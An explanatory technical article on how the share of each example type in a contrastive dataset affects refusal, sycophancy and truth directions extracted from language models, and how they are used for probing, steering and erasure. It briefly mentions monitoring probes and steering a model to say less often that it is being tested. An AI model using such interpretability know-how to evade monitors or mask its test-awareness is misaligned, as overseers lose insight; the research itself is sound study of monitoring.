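# How the mix of examples in a contrastive dataset shapes the behavior direction extracted from it

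## What is a behavior direction, and what goes into the dataset behind it?

A behavior direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent one of the model's behaviors, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or deceiving. They compute it from a contrast set, which contains examples that show the behavior (positives) and examples that do not (negatives). They can use the vector to monitor the behavior, steer the model toward or away from it, or try to remove it. Most behaviors take several forms, and a contrast set rarely contains them in equal numbers. The mix of forms can shape the vector and affect how well it works on a form that is rare in the set.

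### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors with information from the surrounding text, and the model uses the results to assign a probability to every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The model computes new activations for each text, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

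*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how the layers fit together in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at a given position and layer is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space. Moving along a direction in this space changes many of the vector's numbers at once, in fixed proportions.

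The idea that a behavior corresponds to a direction comes from work on word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so the difference between male and female is about the same in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to features in general. Its strong version, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, and researchers have reported refusal, sycophancy and deception as linear features. The transformer architecture also gives a reason to expect such features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun,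 2025) notes that transformers consist largely of linear maps with a constant shift, which can handle a feature stored as a direction with little distortion.

Lee and colleagues warn that two features with the same name may not be the same feature, because each study defines its feature through a particular dataset. In practice, "refusal" in a contrast set means whatever the refusal examples have in common.

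### From one contrast pair to a vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a refusal dataset of 408 contrast pairs built for Meta's Llama 2 models. One pair uses a question about how to plagiarize an essay without detection. Option A offers tips on rewording, and option B declines to help. Both texts in the pair contain the question and the two options, and they differ only in the letter at the end. The text ending in B is the positive example, and the text ending in A is the negative one.

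The researchers run the model on both texts and record the residual stream vector at the final letter, at one chosen layer. They then subtract the negative text's vector from the positive text's. This cancels whatever the plagiarism question contributes equally to both. The difference reflects refusing instead of helping, but also the letter B instead of A and anything peculiar to this question. So they repeat the subtraction for every pair and average the results.

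A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows what averaging does. Suppose one pair gives (3, 1) for the positive example and (1, 2) for the negative, and another gives (5, 4) and (1, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (4, 1), and their mean is (3, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it is −1 in one difference and 1 in the other. The effect of the answer letter cancels in the same way, as long as the refusal is option A about as often as option B.

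Subtracting the average of the two negatives from the average of the two positives also gives (3, 0). The two calculations agree for any set of pairs, which is why the result is called difference-in-means. The result doesn't depend on which positive is paired with which negative. Pairing matters when building the dataset, because it forces the positives and negatives to share the same prompts.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In the toy case, the first pair's difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the mean. Panickssery and colleagues also compared their refusal vector with the activations at each token of a reply. The values were positive for phrases such as "I cannot help" and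 negative for a phrase about hacking a friend's Instagram account.

### Three ways to compute the direction

Difference-in-means is the simplest method and needs no training. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all the single vectors one could add to every negative example, the mean difference brings the negatives closest to their positives in average squared distance. The result holds only on average, and Im and Li point out that the shift may not suit every example. That limit matters when a set contains a small group of unusual pairs.

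A second method applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, to the differences between paired activations. *Representation Engineering*, which popularized this approach in 2023, calls the first component a "reading vector" and typically derives it from 5 to 128 examples. For behaviors such as honesty, it flips the sign of every other difference before the analysis, so that the shift the pairs share shows up as variation. Im and Li compared the methods on Llama 2 using a formula without the flip. For refusal, steering with the mean difference gave the target answer an average probability of 88%, compared with 64% for the principal component. Some of that gap may come from the missing flip, since without it a shift common to all pairs adds nothing to the variance.

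One can also train a linear probe, a small classifier that learns a weight for each dimension of the activation to tell positives from negatives. These weights form a vector that can serve as the behavior direction. Probes often classify a little better than difference-in-means. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression (a common type of probe) and a close relative separated true from false statements most accurately, while the mean difference did reasonably well. But a probe can classify well without its weights pointing along the feature. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how this can happen. If the statements also vary in some way unrelated to truth, turning the probe's direction away from that variation may improve accuracy, but the direction then no longer points along truth. In Im and Li's refusal test, the probe's direction came between the other two, at 79%.

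### Detecting, steering, erasing

To detect a behavior, one takes the dot product of a new activation with the direction and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. This takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind uses probes to catch misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, including probes that failed when they moved from short inputs to long ones. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Undercurrent* (2026), a probe for toxic comments on the small model GPT-2 reached 0.82 to 0.85. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe can score well even when its threshold is badly chosen. *Linear Probes Transfer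 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that problem for harmful requests. The probes kept a similar AUROC on successor models, but a threshold fitted to one dataset did not suit another.

Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector in the residual stream while the model generates text. In the larger of the two Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Large multiples degrade the text. The best layer for detection may not be the best one for steering. In one model studied in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), probe accuracy peaked at layer 27 and the steering effect at layer 20. According to the researcher Tim Hua, Anthropic also used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its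 2025 release, partly with vectors from contrast pairs, and this reduced how often the model said it was being tested.

Erasure aims to stop any linear classifier from telling the positives from the negatives. The simplest version subtracts from each activation its component along the direction. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, shows that a constant guess has as low an average prediction error as any linear classifier if and only if the positives and negatives have the same mean. Erasure in this sense therefore means making the difference-in-means zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means can still leave some AUROC above 0.5, because AUROC measures ranking rather than prediction error. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), removing one learned direction for whether an answer is correct lowered a Llama model's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.48.

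### A contrast set of 100 refusals

Suppose a researcher wants a refusal direction and collects 100 contrast pairs, each made of a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt. In 90 of them, the user asks for something dangerous, such as help with building a bomb. In the other 10, the user asks something the model cannot know, such as what the user had for breakfast. Complying means giving instructions in the bomb example and making something up in the breakfast example, so the compliant answers, which are the negatives, also differ in kind.

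Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge are two sub-behaviors of refusal. Examples can also differ in setting, meaning their topic, format or source. For example, the dangerous requests might all concern chemistry, or all come from one website. A "variant" is either a sub-behavior or a setting. A variant's share is the fraction of the set that belongs to it, here 90% and 10%. Shares don't depend on the size of the set, so 900 and 100 pairs would give the same shares as 90 and 10.

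People call a dataset "imbalanced" for at least four separate reasons. The table gives an example of each, with the balanced case on top.

| Contrast set | Refusals (dangerous / unanswerable) | Compliant answers (dangerous / unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Unequal shares of variants | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| Missing variant | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Unequal numbers of positives and negatives | 90 / 10 | 18 / 2 |
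| Shares that differ between positives and negatives | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 |

The researcher's set contains both variants in unequal shares, so the 10 unanswerable questions have only a small effect on the average. Without those 10, the set would have a coverage problem, because it would contain no information about how this model refuses when it lacks knowledge, and reweighting the remaining pairs couldn't supply it. The 90/10 set already has a different coverage problem, because none of its 100 pairs involve requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals of such requests as another form of refusal, and its evidence suggests that these forms have distinct directions.

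In machine learning, class imbalance usually means unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. Here the researcher has kept all 100 refusals but only 20 of the compliant answers, with the same proportions of each kind of example. Difference-in-means averages each side separately, so if the 20 were chosen at random, the vector gets noisier but doesn't shift in any particular direction. A trained probe is affected more, because with five refusals for every compliant answer, it can reduce its training error by favoring the refusal label, which shifts its threshold.

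In the last row of the table, dangerous requests make up 90% of the refusals but only half of the compliant answers. The two averages therefore differ in topic as well as in behavior, and subtracting one from the other no longer removes the topic. The resulting vector would respond somewhat to any talk of bombs, whether or not the model refused. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that other factors that co-occur in the data may contaminate the direction. Using the same prompt for both responses in a pair prevents this particular confound, but a common method for extracting a refusal direction doesn't use such pairs. Joad and colleagues, following earlier work, averaged activations over 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign prompts, so the requests differ along with the responses.

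### One behavior, one vector

The contrastive work of 2023 mostly treated a behavior as one thing. *Representation Engineering* derives a single reading vector for a concept such as honesty. Panickssery and colleagues extracted one vector per behavior, even though their sycophancy examples came from two datasets, one about natural language processing and one about politics, and their hallucination examples were of two types. In one type the model invents a falsehood unprompted, and in the other it goes along with a false premise in the question. Joad and colleagues criticize earlier research on refusal for putting diverse safety violations into a single class. *The Geometry of Truth* was one exception, since it tested probes trained on one set of true and false statements on other sets.

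The approach had some success. In the larger Llama 2 model, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, the opposite of the intended effect. Both vectors came from mixed sets of 1,000 pairs, but the experiment did not vary either mix, so these results don't show whether the mix helped, hurt or made no difference.

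The 100 refusals would also yield a single vector, called "refusal" with no mention of bombs or breakfasts. How does the 90/10 split affect that vector?

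## How does the mix enter the direction?

Of the 100 refusals, 90 give differences from dangerous requests and 10 give differences from unanswerable questions. The average of all 100 differences is 0.9 times the average for dangerous requests plus 0.1 times the average for unanswerable questions. Each of these two averages is a variant direction, the vector the researcher would get from that variant alone. The pooled direction, the vector from the whole set, is the average of the variant directions weighted by each variant's share of the examples.

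When the refusals and the compliant answers have different mixes of topics, the vector encodes that difference as well as the difference between refusing and complying.

### A weighted average plus a confound

Suppose variant k makes up a share pₖ of the positives and a share qₖ of the negatives. Let aₖ be the mean activation of its positives and bₖ the mean activation of its negatives. The mean of all positives is then Σ pₖaₖ, the mean of all negatives is Σ qₖbₖ, and the difference-in-means is

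D = Σ pₖaₖ − Σ qₖbₖ.

Now describe each variant by two other vectors: its variant direction dₖ = aₖ − bₖ, and the midpoint between its two means, mₖ = (aₖ + bₖ)/2. The positives of the variant lie half a step above the midpoint, so aₖ = mₖ + dₖ/2, and the negatives lie half a step below, so bₖ = mₖ − dₖ/2. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

D = Σ ½(pₖ + qₖ) dₖ + Σ (pₖ − qₖ) mₖ.

The left-hand sum is a weighted average of the variant directions. Each weight is the average of the variant's share among positives and its share among negatives, and the weights add up to 1. The right-hand sum is a confound. It adds each variant's midpoint in proportion to the gap between those two shares. The midpoint reflects what the variant's examples have in common whether or not the model refuses, such as talk of explosives. The confound disappears if each variant's two shares are equal.

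In one of the sets described earlier, dangerous requests made up 90% of the refusals but only half of the compliant answers. The weights on the variant directions are 0.7 and 0.3. The share gaps are 0.4 and −0.4, so the confound is 0.4 times the vector from the midpoint of the unanswerable questions to the midpoint of the dangerous requests. That vector is unrelated to refusing. If the two topics lie far apart in activation space, as they well might, the confound can outweigh the rest of the extracted direction.

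Demographers have used the same identity since 1955, with death rates in place of activations. One country may have a higher death rate than another because people of a given age die more often there, or because a larger share of its people are old. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes how the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa separated the two effects. She multiplied the differences in age-specific rates by the average age shares, and the differences in age shares by the average rates. Using averages in both places is a convention. D can also be written as Σ pₖdₖ + Σ (pₖ − qₖ)bₖ, which takes the negatives as the reference and would change the weights in the example from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1. The total stays the same, so how much of a given vector counts as confound depends partly on which version is used. When the shares are matched, the confound is zero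 in every version.

### How much damage the confound does

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound of this kind in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. From these they built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural topic proportions and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean.

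In the skewed dataset, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Its steering score, which combines how well the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, fell by 46%, from 0.565 with the balanced dataset to 0.306, on a scale that runs to 2. When the researchers subtracted the topic component from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the balanced score. The skew had also changed the weights on the variant directions, but removing the topic component was enough to undo the loss, so the topic confound caused nearly all the harm in this experiment.

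Positives and negatives can differ in more than topic. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and warns that the direction may encode any of these instead of the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for an age vector pair "a young woman" with "an old man", the vector changes gender along with age. In terms of the identity, men make up all of the positives and none of the negatives, so the share gap is as large as it can be and the vector contains the whole difference between the male and female midpoints. Reweighting cannot separate age from gender, because the set contains no young men or old women.

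The same thing can happen when the contrast looks clean. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Their positive prompts asked for a decision under one of the frameworks, and their negative prompts asked for a decision and its reasons but named no framework. The prompts therefore differed both in which framework they requested and in whether they requested one at all. The second difference dominated in three open models, where the part that distinguishes the two vectors made up only 5 to 8% of a vector's squared length. On new dilemmas, steering with either vector moved the scores for both frameworks in much the same way, whereas prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered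 the other's. Because the confound was present in all the positives and none of the negatives, the remedy would be different negatives, such as requests for the competing framework.

### Two variants at 90/10

If the researcher has avoided these problems and both sides of the contrast set have the same 90/10 split, the mix affects the extracted direction only through the weighted average. That effect depends on the angle between the variant directions.

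If two variant directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, the pooled direction v = 0.9d₁ + 0.1d₂ has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the majority direction d₁ and 0.30 with the minority direction d₂. For the minority, the dot product v · d₂ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The length of v is √(0.81 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.09 × 0.2) = √0.856 ≈ 0.925, so the cosine similarity is 0.28 / 0.925 ≈ 0.30. The table gives the results for other angles between the variants.

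| Cosine between the variant directions | 90/10 split: pooled with majority | 90/10 split: pooled with minority | 50/50 split: pooled with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.63 |

When the two variants' directions have a cosine of 0.8, the minority variant matches the extracted direction almost as well under the 90/10 split as under the even one. If the two directions were identical, the split would make no difference. Imbalance therefore matters only to the extent that the variant directions differ, which has to be measured in real models. Under the 90/10 split, if the cosine between the variant directions falls below about −0.11, the minority's cosine with the extracted direction turns negative. Steering toward "refusal" with such a vector would push the model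 slightly away from the minority's kind of refusal.

A researcher who wants one vector for both variants can align it much better with the minority while losing little alignment with the majority, but only up to a point. When the two variants' directions have a cosine of 0.2, raising the minority's share from 10% to 30% lifts its cosine with the pooled direction from 0.30 to 0.54, while the majority's drops from 0.99 to 0.93. Raising the share to 50% lowers the majority's cosine further, to 0.77.

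Whether the 90/10 vector is wrong depends on what it is for. Im and Li proved that the mean difference is the single shift that minimizes average squared distance, but that average is taken over the dataset's own mix. In the example with cosine 0.2, ignoring the scatter within each variant, the average squared distance on a 90/10 set is 0.14 with the 90/10 vector and 0.40 with the 50/50 vector. The 90/10 vector is therefore the better choice for someone who expects nine dangerous requests for every unanswerable question and cares only about the average.

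But the vector works unevenly, which the average does not show. At full strength, it shifts the mean of the majority's negatives to 0.13 from the mean of its positives. For the minority, the same shift increases that distance from 1 to 1.14, moving the negatives farther from their target. The 90/10 vector would bring them closer only if the cosine between the two variant directions were above about 0.38.

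The same numbers apply when the direction is used for detection. Projecting onto the pooled direction keeps 99% of the distance between the mean positive and the mean negative for the majority, and 30% for the minority. Whether 30% is enough to tell the minority's positives from its negatives depends on how widely the scores spread around their means.

### Longer differences count for more

The example assumed that both variant directions have length 1. Real directions can differ in length, and difference-in-means doesn't rescale them. If the minority's differences are three times as long as the majority's, the majority contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the pooled vector and the minority contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so a 90/10 split acts like 75/25. At a cosine of 0.2, the minority's alignment with the pooled direction rises from 0.30 to 0.48. If the minority's differences are only a third as long,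 the split acts like 96/4 and the alignment falls to 0.24.

A variant direction can be short because the individual differences are short, or because they are long but point in different directions and partly cancel. A variant's effective weight is therefore its share of the examples, times the average length of its differences, times how well those differences agree in direction, so counting examples is not enough to determine it.

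Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, contrasted correct and wrong answers to the same question and measured how long the difference vectors were and how closely they agreed in direction. They sorted the questions by how much more probability the model gave to one answer than to the other. An answer's probability here is the total over all continuations that lead to it, which the paper calls the mass of its "answer basin". They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions from each of two benchmarks, one on social bias (BBQ) and one on safety (SafetyBench). Questions with a larger gap in mass had longer difference vectors, and these agreed more closely in direction. Plain averaging therefore gives the most weight to questions on which the model assigns much more probability to one answer.

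Even so, this extra weight hardly affected the vector's direction, which stayed almost the same when Yu and colleagues scaled every difference to the same length before averaging. Under the identity, changing the weights rotates an average only if its parts point in different directions, and here the long and short differences apparently pointed the same way. Length did affect steering strength. Vectors from large-gap questions steered more strongly, and setting all the vectors to equal length removed much of that advantage. Each of these tests used a single benchmark, and they don't show what normalizing would do in a set where a minority variant has both longer differences and a different direction.

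In the same work, Yu and colleagues also extracted directions that clearly differ. They averaged 80 correct-minus-wrong differences from questions where the model gave more probability to the correct answer, and another 80 from questions where it gave more to the wrong one. In a two-dimensional projection, the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, although both contrasted correct answers with wrong ones. A projection can exaggerate such an opposition, but probes gave similar results. The researchers trained a separate set of probes on each kind of question, with identical labels, and tested both sets on the same new questions. The baseline was to pick the answer whose words are most probable on average under the model. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the probes trained on questions where the model favored the correct answer beat the baseline, and the other probes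 fell below it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that directions named after correctness or safety largely track the model's own answer probabilities. They trained probes only on wrong answers, to rank them by the probability the model gave each one. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, against 50% for the baseline. In Gemma-3-4B, a single steering vector built to favor correct answers favored whichever answer already had more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

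A contrast set can be balanced by topic and still have a skew that sorting by topic won't reveal. If the model already prefers the right answer on 90% of the questions, the other 10% form a minority variant whose direction may oppose the majority's.

### More examples do not correct the mix

Any contrast set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different vector. This sampling error shrinks as the set grows. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, for directions separating examples of a concept from randomly chosen ones, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The result covers difference-in-means, logistic regression and support vector machines, and experiments on images, tables and text agreed with it.

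In practice, the direction stabilizes with relatively few pairs. Braun compared steering vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of the same dataset. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they shared its mix on average. The high similarity therefore shows that the vector is stable, but not whether the mix suits the intended use.

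Collecting more pairs at the same split does not shrink the error due to the mix. In the example with cosine 0.2, the 90/10 and 50/50 vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84 however many pairs go into each, so more data at a 90/10 split only brings the estimate closer to the 90/10 vector.

A rough calculation compares the two errors. Suppose noise gives a 90/10 vector from 100 pairs a cosine of 0.9 with the vector that unlimited data would give, which is about the level Braun found. Suppose also that the noise is unrelated to either variant direction, which is plausible in a space with thousands of dimensions. The estimated vector then has a cosine of about 0.27 with the minority direction. Using 1,000 or even 10,000 pairs raises this only to 0.30. Balancing the original 100 pairs instead, with the same amount of noise, would raise it to about 0.67.

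Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem has the same limit. It holds the concept examples fixed while the number of random examples grows. The direction converges, but to a vector that still depends on which concept examples the researcher chose. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which directions learned for the same concept from different datasets could have low cosine similarity. Larger samples from each dataset would not make such directions more similar.

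Ten minority pairs give a noisy estimate of their own variant direction. This does little harm in a 90/10 average, because the estimate has a weight of only 0.1. Raising that weight afterward reduces the error from the mix but increases the error from noise.

### Principal components

Other extraction methods weight the same examples differently. Principal component analysis, in the form that Im and Li tested, picks up only how the pairs differ from one another, so it misses any shift that all pairs share.

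With two variants and no noise, all the variation lies between the variants, so the first component points along d₁ − d₂, the vector that distinguishes one kind of refusal from the other. At 50/50, with directions of equal length, it is perpendicular to the pooled direction. Balancing the set makes this problem worse, because the variance between two variants is proportional to the product of their shares, which is 0.25 at 50/50 but only 0.09 at 90/10. In real data, the first component follows this axis only if the variation between variants exceeds every other source of variation.

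Flipping the sign of every other difference, as *Representation Engineering* does, largely solves the problem. The shares then affect the direction differently, because the method uses squared lengths. At 90/10 and a cosine of 0.2, the first component has a cosine of 0.22 with the minority direction, compared with 0.30 for difference-in-means. But if the minority's differences are three times as long, their squared lengths are nine times as large, which exactly offsets the 9-to-1 shares. The component then has a cosine of 0.77 with each variant's direction, while difference-in-means would still weight the variants 75/25.

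The choice of method hardly matters when the differences in a set are nearly alike. In Xu and Sun's ethics experiments, the principal component of the differences, computed without subtracting their mean, had a cosine above 0.999 with the mean difference, and a trained classifier gave almost the same direction. Im and Li found much larger disagreements when they compared the methods on seven behaviors in a Llama 2 model. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference steered best for all seven. The gap was widest for self-awareness, where the target answer reached an average probability of 65% with the mean difference, 40% with a classifier's direction and 36% with the principal component of the differences. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the positives and negatives differed along a line nearly perpendicular to that component. On open-ended questions, the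 mean difference had the largest effect for four behaviors and the classifier for the other three. Im and Li didn't vary the mix within any dataset, so their results show that the choice of method matters but don't isolate the effect of the mix.

### Trained classifiers

Im and Li show that if a linear classifier starts training from zero weights, with as many positives as negatives, the first step moves the weights exactly along the mean difference. At that point, the share of each kind of example in the dataset affects the classifier's direction as much as it affects the difference-in-means direction.

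In later steps, each example contributes in proportion to the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. Suppose the classifier now gives the correct label a probability of 95% on majority examples but only 70% on minority examples. With a 90/10 mix, the contributions are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the next step weights the variants 60/40. Training thus shifts weight toward examples that the majority's direction classifies poorly. In a small set, these can include mislabeled or odd examples as well as a minority variant.

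If a straight boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, very long training leads to the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only those nearest examples affect the result, so duplicating an example changes nothing. The mix still matters because a larger group tends to contain more extreme members, and these can be the examples nearest the boundary. On average, the largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 lies about 2.5 above.

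*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a set with mismatched shares. In its model, each example has a label and an unrelated attribute that usually go together. For example, most refusals might concern bombs and most compliant answers breakfasts. Examples that break the pattern form the small groups. The behavior shifts activations by the same vector in both variants, so the weighted-average part of the identity gives exactly the right direction, and any error comes entirely from the confound. If requests about bombs make up 90% of the refusals and 10% of the compliant answers, difference-in-means contains 0.8 times the difference between the topics.

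The maximum-margin classifier's direction includes the topic either in full or not at all. If the data have tails like those of a normal distribution, and the large groups are so much larger that their outliers reach far beyond those of the small groups, the classifier learns the same direction it would have learned without the small groups, which includes the topic in full. If the data are uniform, with a hard edge and no tails, the outliers of large and small groups reach equally far, and the direction doesn't include the topic.

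Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the direction in the normal case as "biased towards the smaller group", meaning that the boundary tilts into the region where the small groups' examples lie and misclassifies more of them. They found the same pattern in a standard set of celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. A classifier for blond hair was right 95% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on its worst group. Retraining its last layer on a balanced subset raised accuracy on that group to 83% and lowered overall accuracy by four points.

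Their theorems don't cover datasets like the 100 refusals, where each topic has the same share of both classes and so doesn't help predict the label. Most probes also stop well short of the maximum margin, because researchers limit the size of the weights or end training early. A probe with a strict limit stays close to the mean difference and keeps its 90/10 weights, while a probe with a looser limit depends more on the examples nearest the boundary. Two probes trained on the same refusals can therefore give the breakfast questions quite different weights.

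## Do the forms of one behavior have different directions?

The 90/10 split matters only if refusing a dangerous request and refusing an unanswerable question have different directions in the model. Measurements on refusal and sycophancy show that the forms of one behavior usually have different directions, separated by anything from a small angle to roughly a right angle. They also show that vectors with quite different directions can have much the same effect.

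### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took prompts from four benchmarks, sorted them into 11 groups and computed a refusal direction for each group in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The 55 cosine similarities between these directions range from −0.06 to 0.92, and a clustering algorithm splits the groups into two families. Seven groups form a family about safety and content policy, which includes hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a human. The average cosine is 0.71 within the safety family, 0.64 within the other family and 0.42 between the two.

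The table lists five of the pairs. Its last column shows the result of the weighted-average formula for a mix of 90% the first group and 10% the second, assuming that both directions have the same length. XSTest is a benchmark of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Majority / minority | Cosine between the two | Minority's cosine with the 90/10 vector |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes / hate speech | 0.92 | 0.93 |
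| Help with crimes / indeterminate questions | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| General safety / indeterminate questions | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| General safety / incomplete requests | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| XSTest / incomplete requests | −0.06 | 0.05 |

If the breakfast questions behave like the indeterminate group, the researcher's vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.40 with the breakfast questions' direction, depending on which set of dangerous requests makes up the other 90%.

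Noise can produce low cosines too, because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a vector that marks when a model is about to give up a correct answer because the user disputes it. A difference-in-means vector computed from 52 examples on 13 questions reached an AUROC of 0.81 on those examples but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With the full dataset, the best held-out scores were 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other, about what shuffled labels can give. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had objected at all, so the method itself worked. A low cosine between such a "capitulation" vector and another sycophancy vector would not be evidence that the two behaviors have different directions, since noise alone could produce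 it.

The refusal directions pass this kind of check. When Joad and colleagues redrew the small sets of prompts within a group, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. Sampling noise of that size would lower the cosine between two groups' directions by only about 2%, so the differences between groups cannot be explained by noisy estimates of a single refusal direction.

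The choice of negatives matters more. Ten of the 11 groups share one pool of harmless prompts, so their directions are computed by subtracting the same mean, which alone makes them look alike. If the means of two refusal groups and the harmless pool are equally far from one another, the two directions form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the refusals have nothing in common. The average cosine of 0.42 between the two families is therefore not evidence of a shared refusal component.

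Besides calling for different kinds of refusal, the prompts come from different benchmarks and may differ in topic. The safety direction from the CoCoNot benchmark has a cosine of 0.72 with the indeterminate direction, which comes from the same benchmark, but only 0.66 with the general safety direction, which comes from another benchmark. The source of the prompts evidently affects the direction. To check for topic, Joad and colleagues labeled every refusal prompt with one of 18 subjects. No subject made up more than 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 groups. The groups therefore don't divide cleanly by topic, but a topic could still be more common in some groups than in others.

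They also had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction, keeping the topic but changing the kind of refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by 7 or less, and two of them had the opposite of the intended effect. So the kind of refusal can affect the direction even when the topic stays fixed, but the evidence is strong for only one of the six changes.

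### Different directions, similar steering

When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma at full strength, each of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions all control refusal in the same way. But differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything. At 30% of that strength, the directions in the safety family made Gemma refuse 56 to 82% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 38 to 40%.

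Much of this gap is a difference in strength. With the crime direction applied at 30% strength, the model refused 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as human had to be applied at 60% strength to reach the same 66%, and at that strength the model refused 100% of harmful prompts. The trade-off between refusing and over-refusing was thus nearly the same, although the two directions have a cosine of only 0.41. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B was an exception, leaving both rates close to their unsteered level of 50%.

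The directions differed more in the reason the model gave for refusing. Gemma always cited its own limits when steered with the direction for human-like requests or the one for requests beyond its abilities, even though the prompts were harmful. With the professional-advice direction, it always cited safety or ethics. Llama-3-8B followed this pattern less closely, and the direction for human-like requests most often produced safety reasons.

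Two dissimilar directions can have the same effect on whether a model refuses. For example, the vectors (0.77, 0.63) and (0.77, −0.63) have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. Suppose the decision to refuse depends only on the first coordinate, and the wording of the refusal depends on the second. Adding either vector then has the same effect on the decision, but the two vectors shift the wording in opposite directions.

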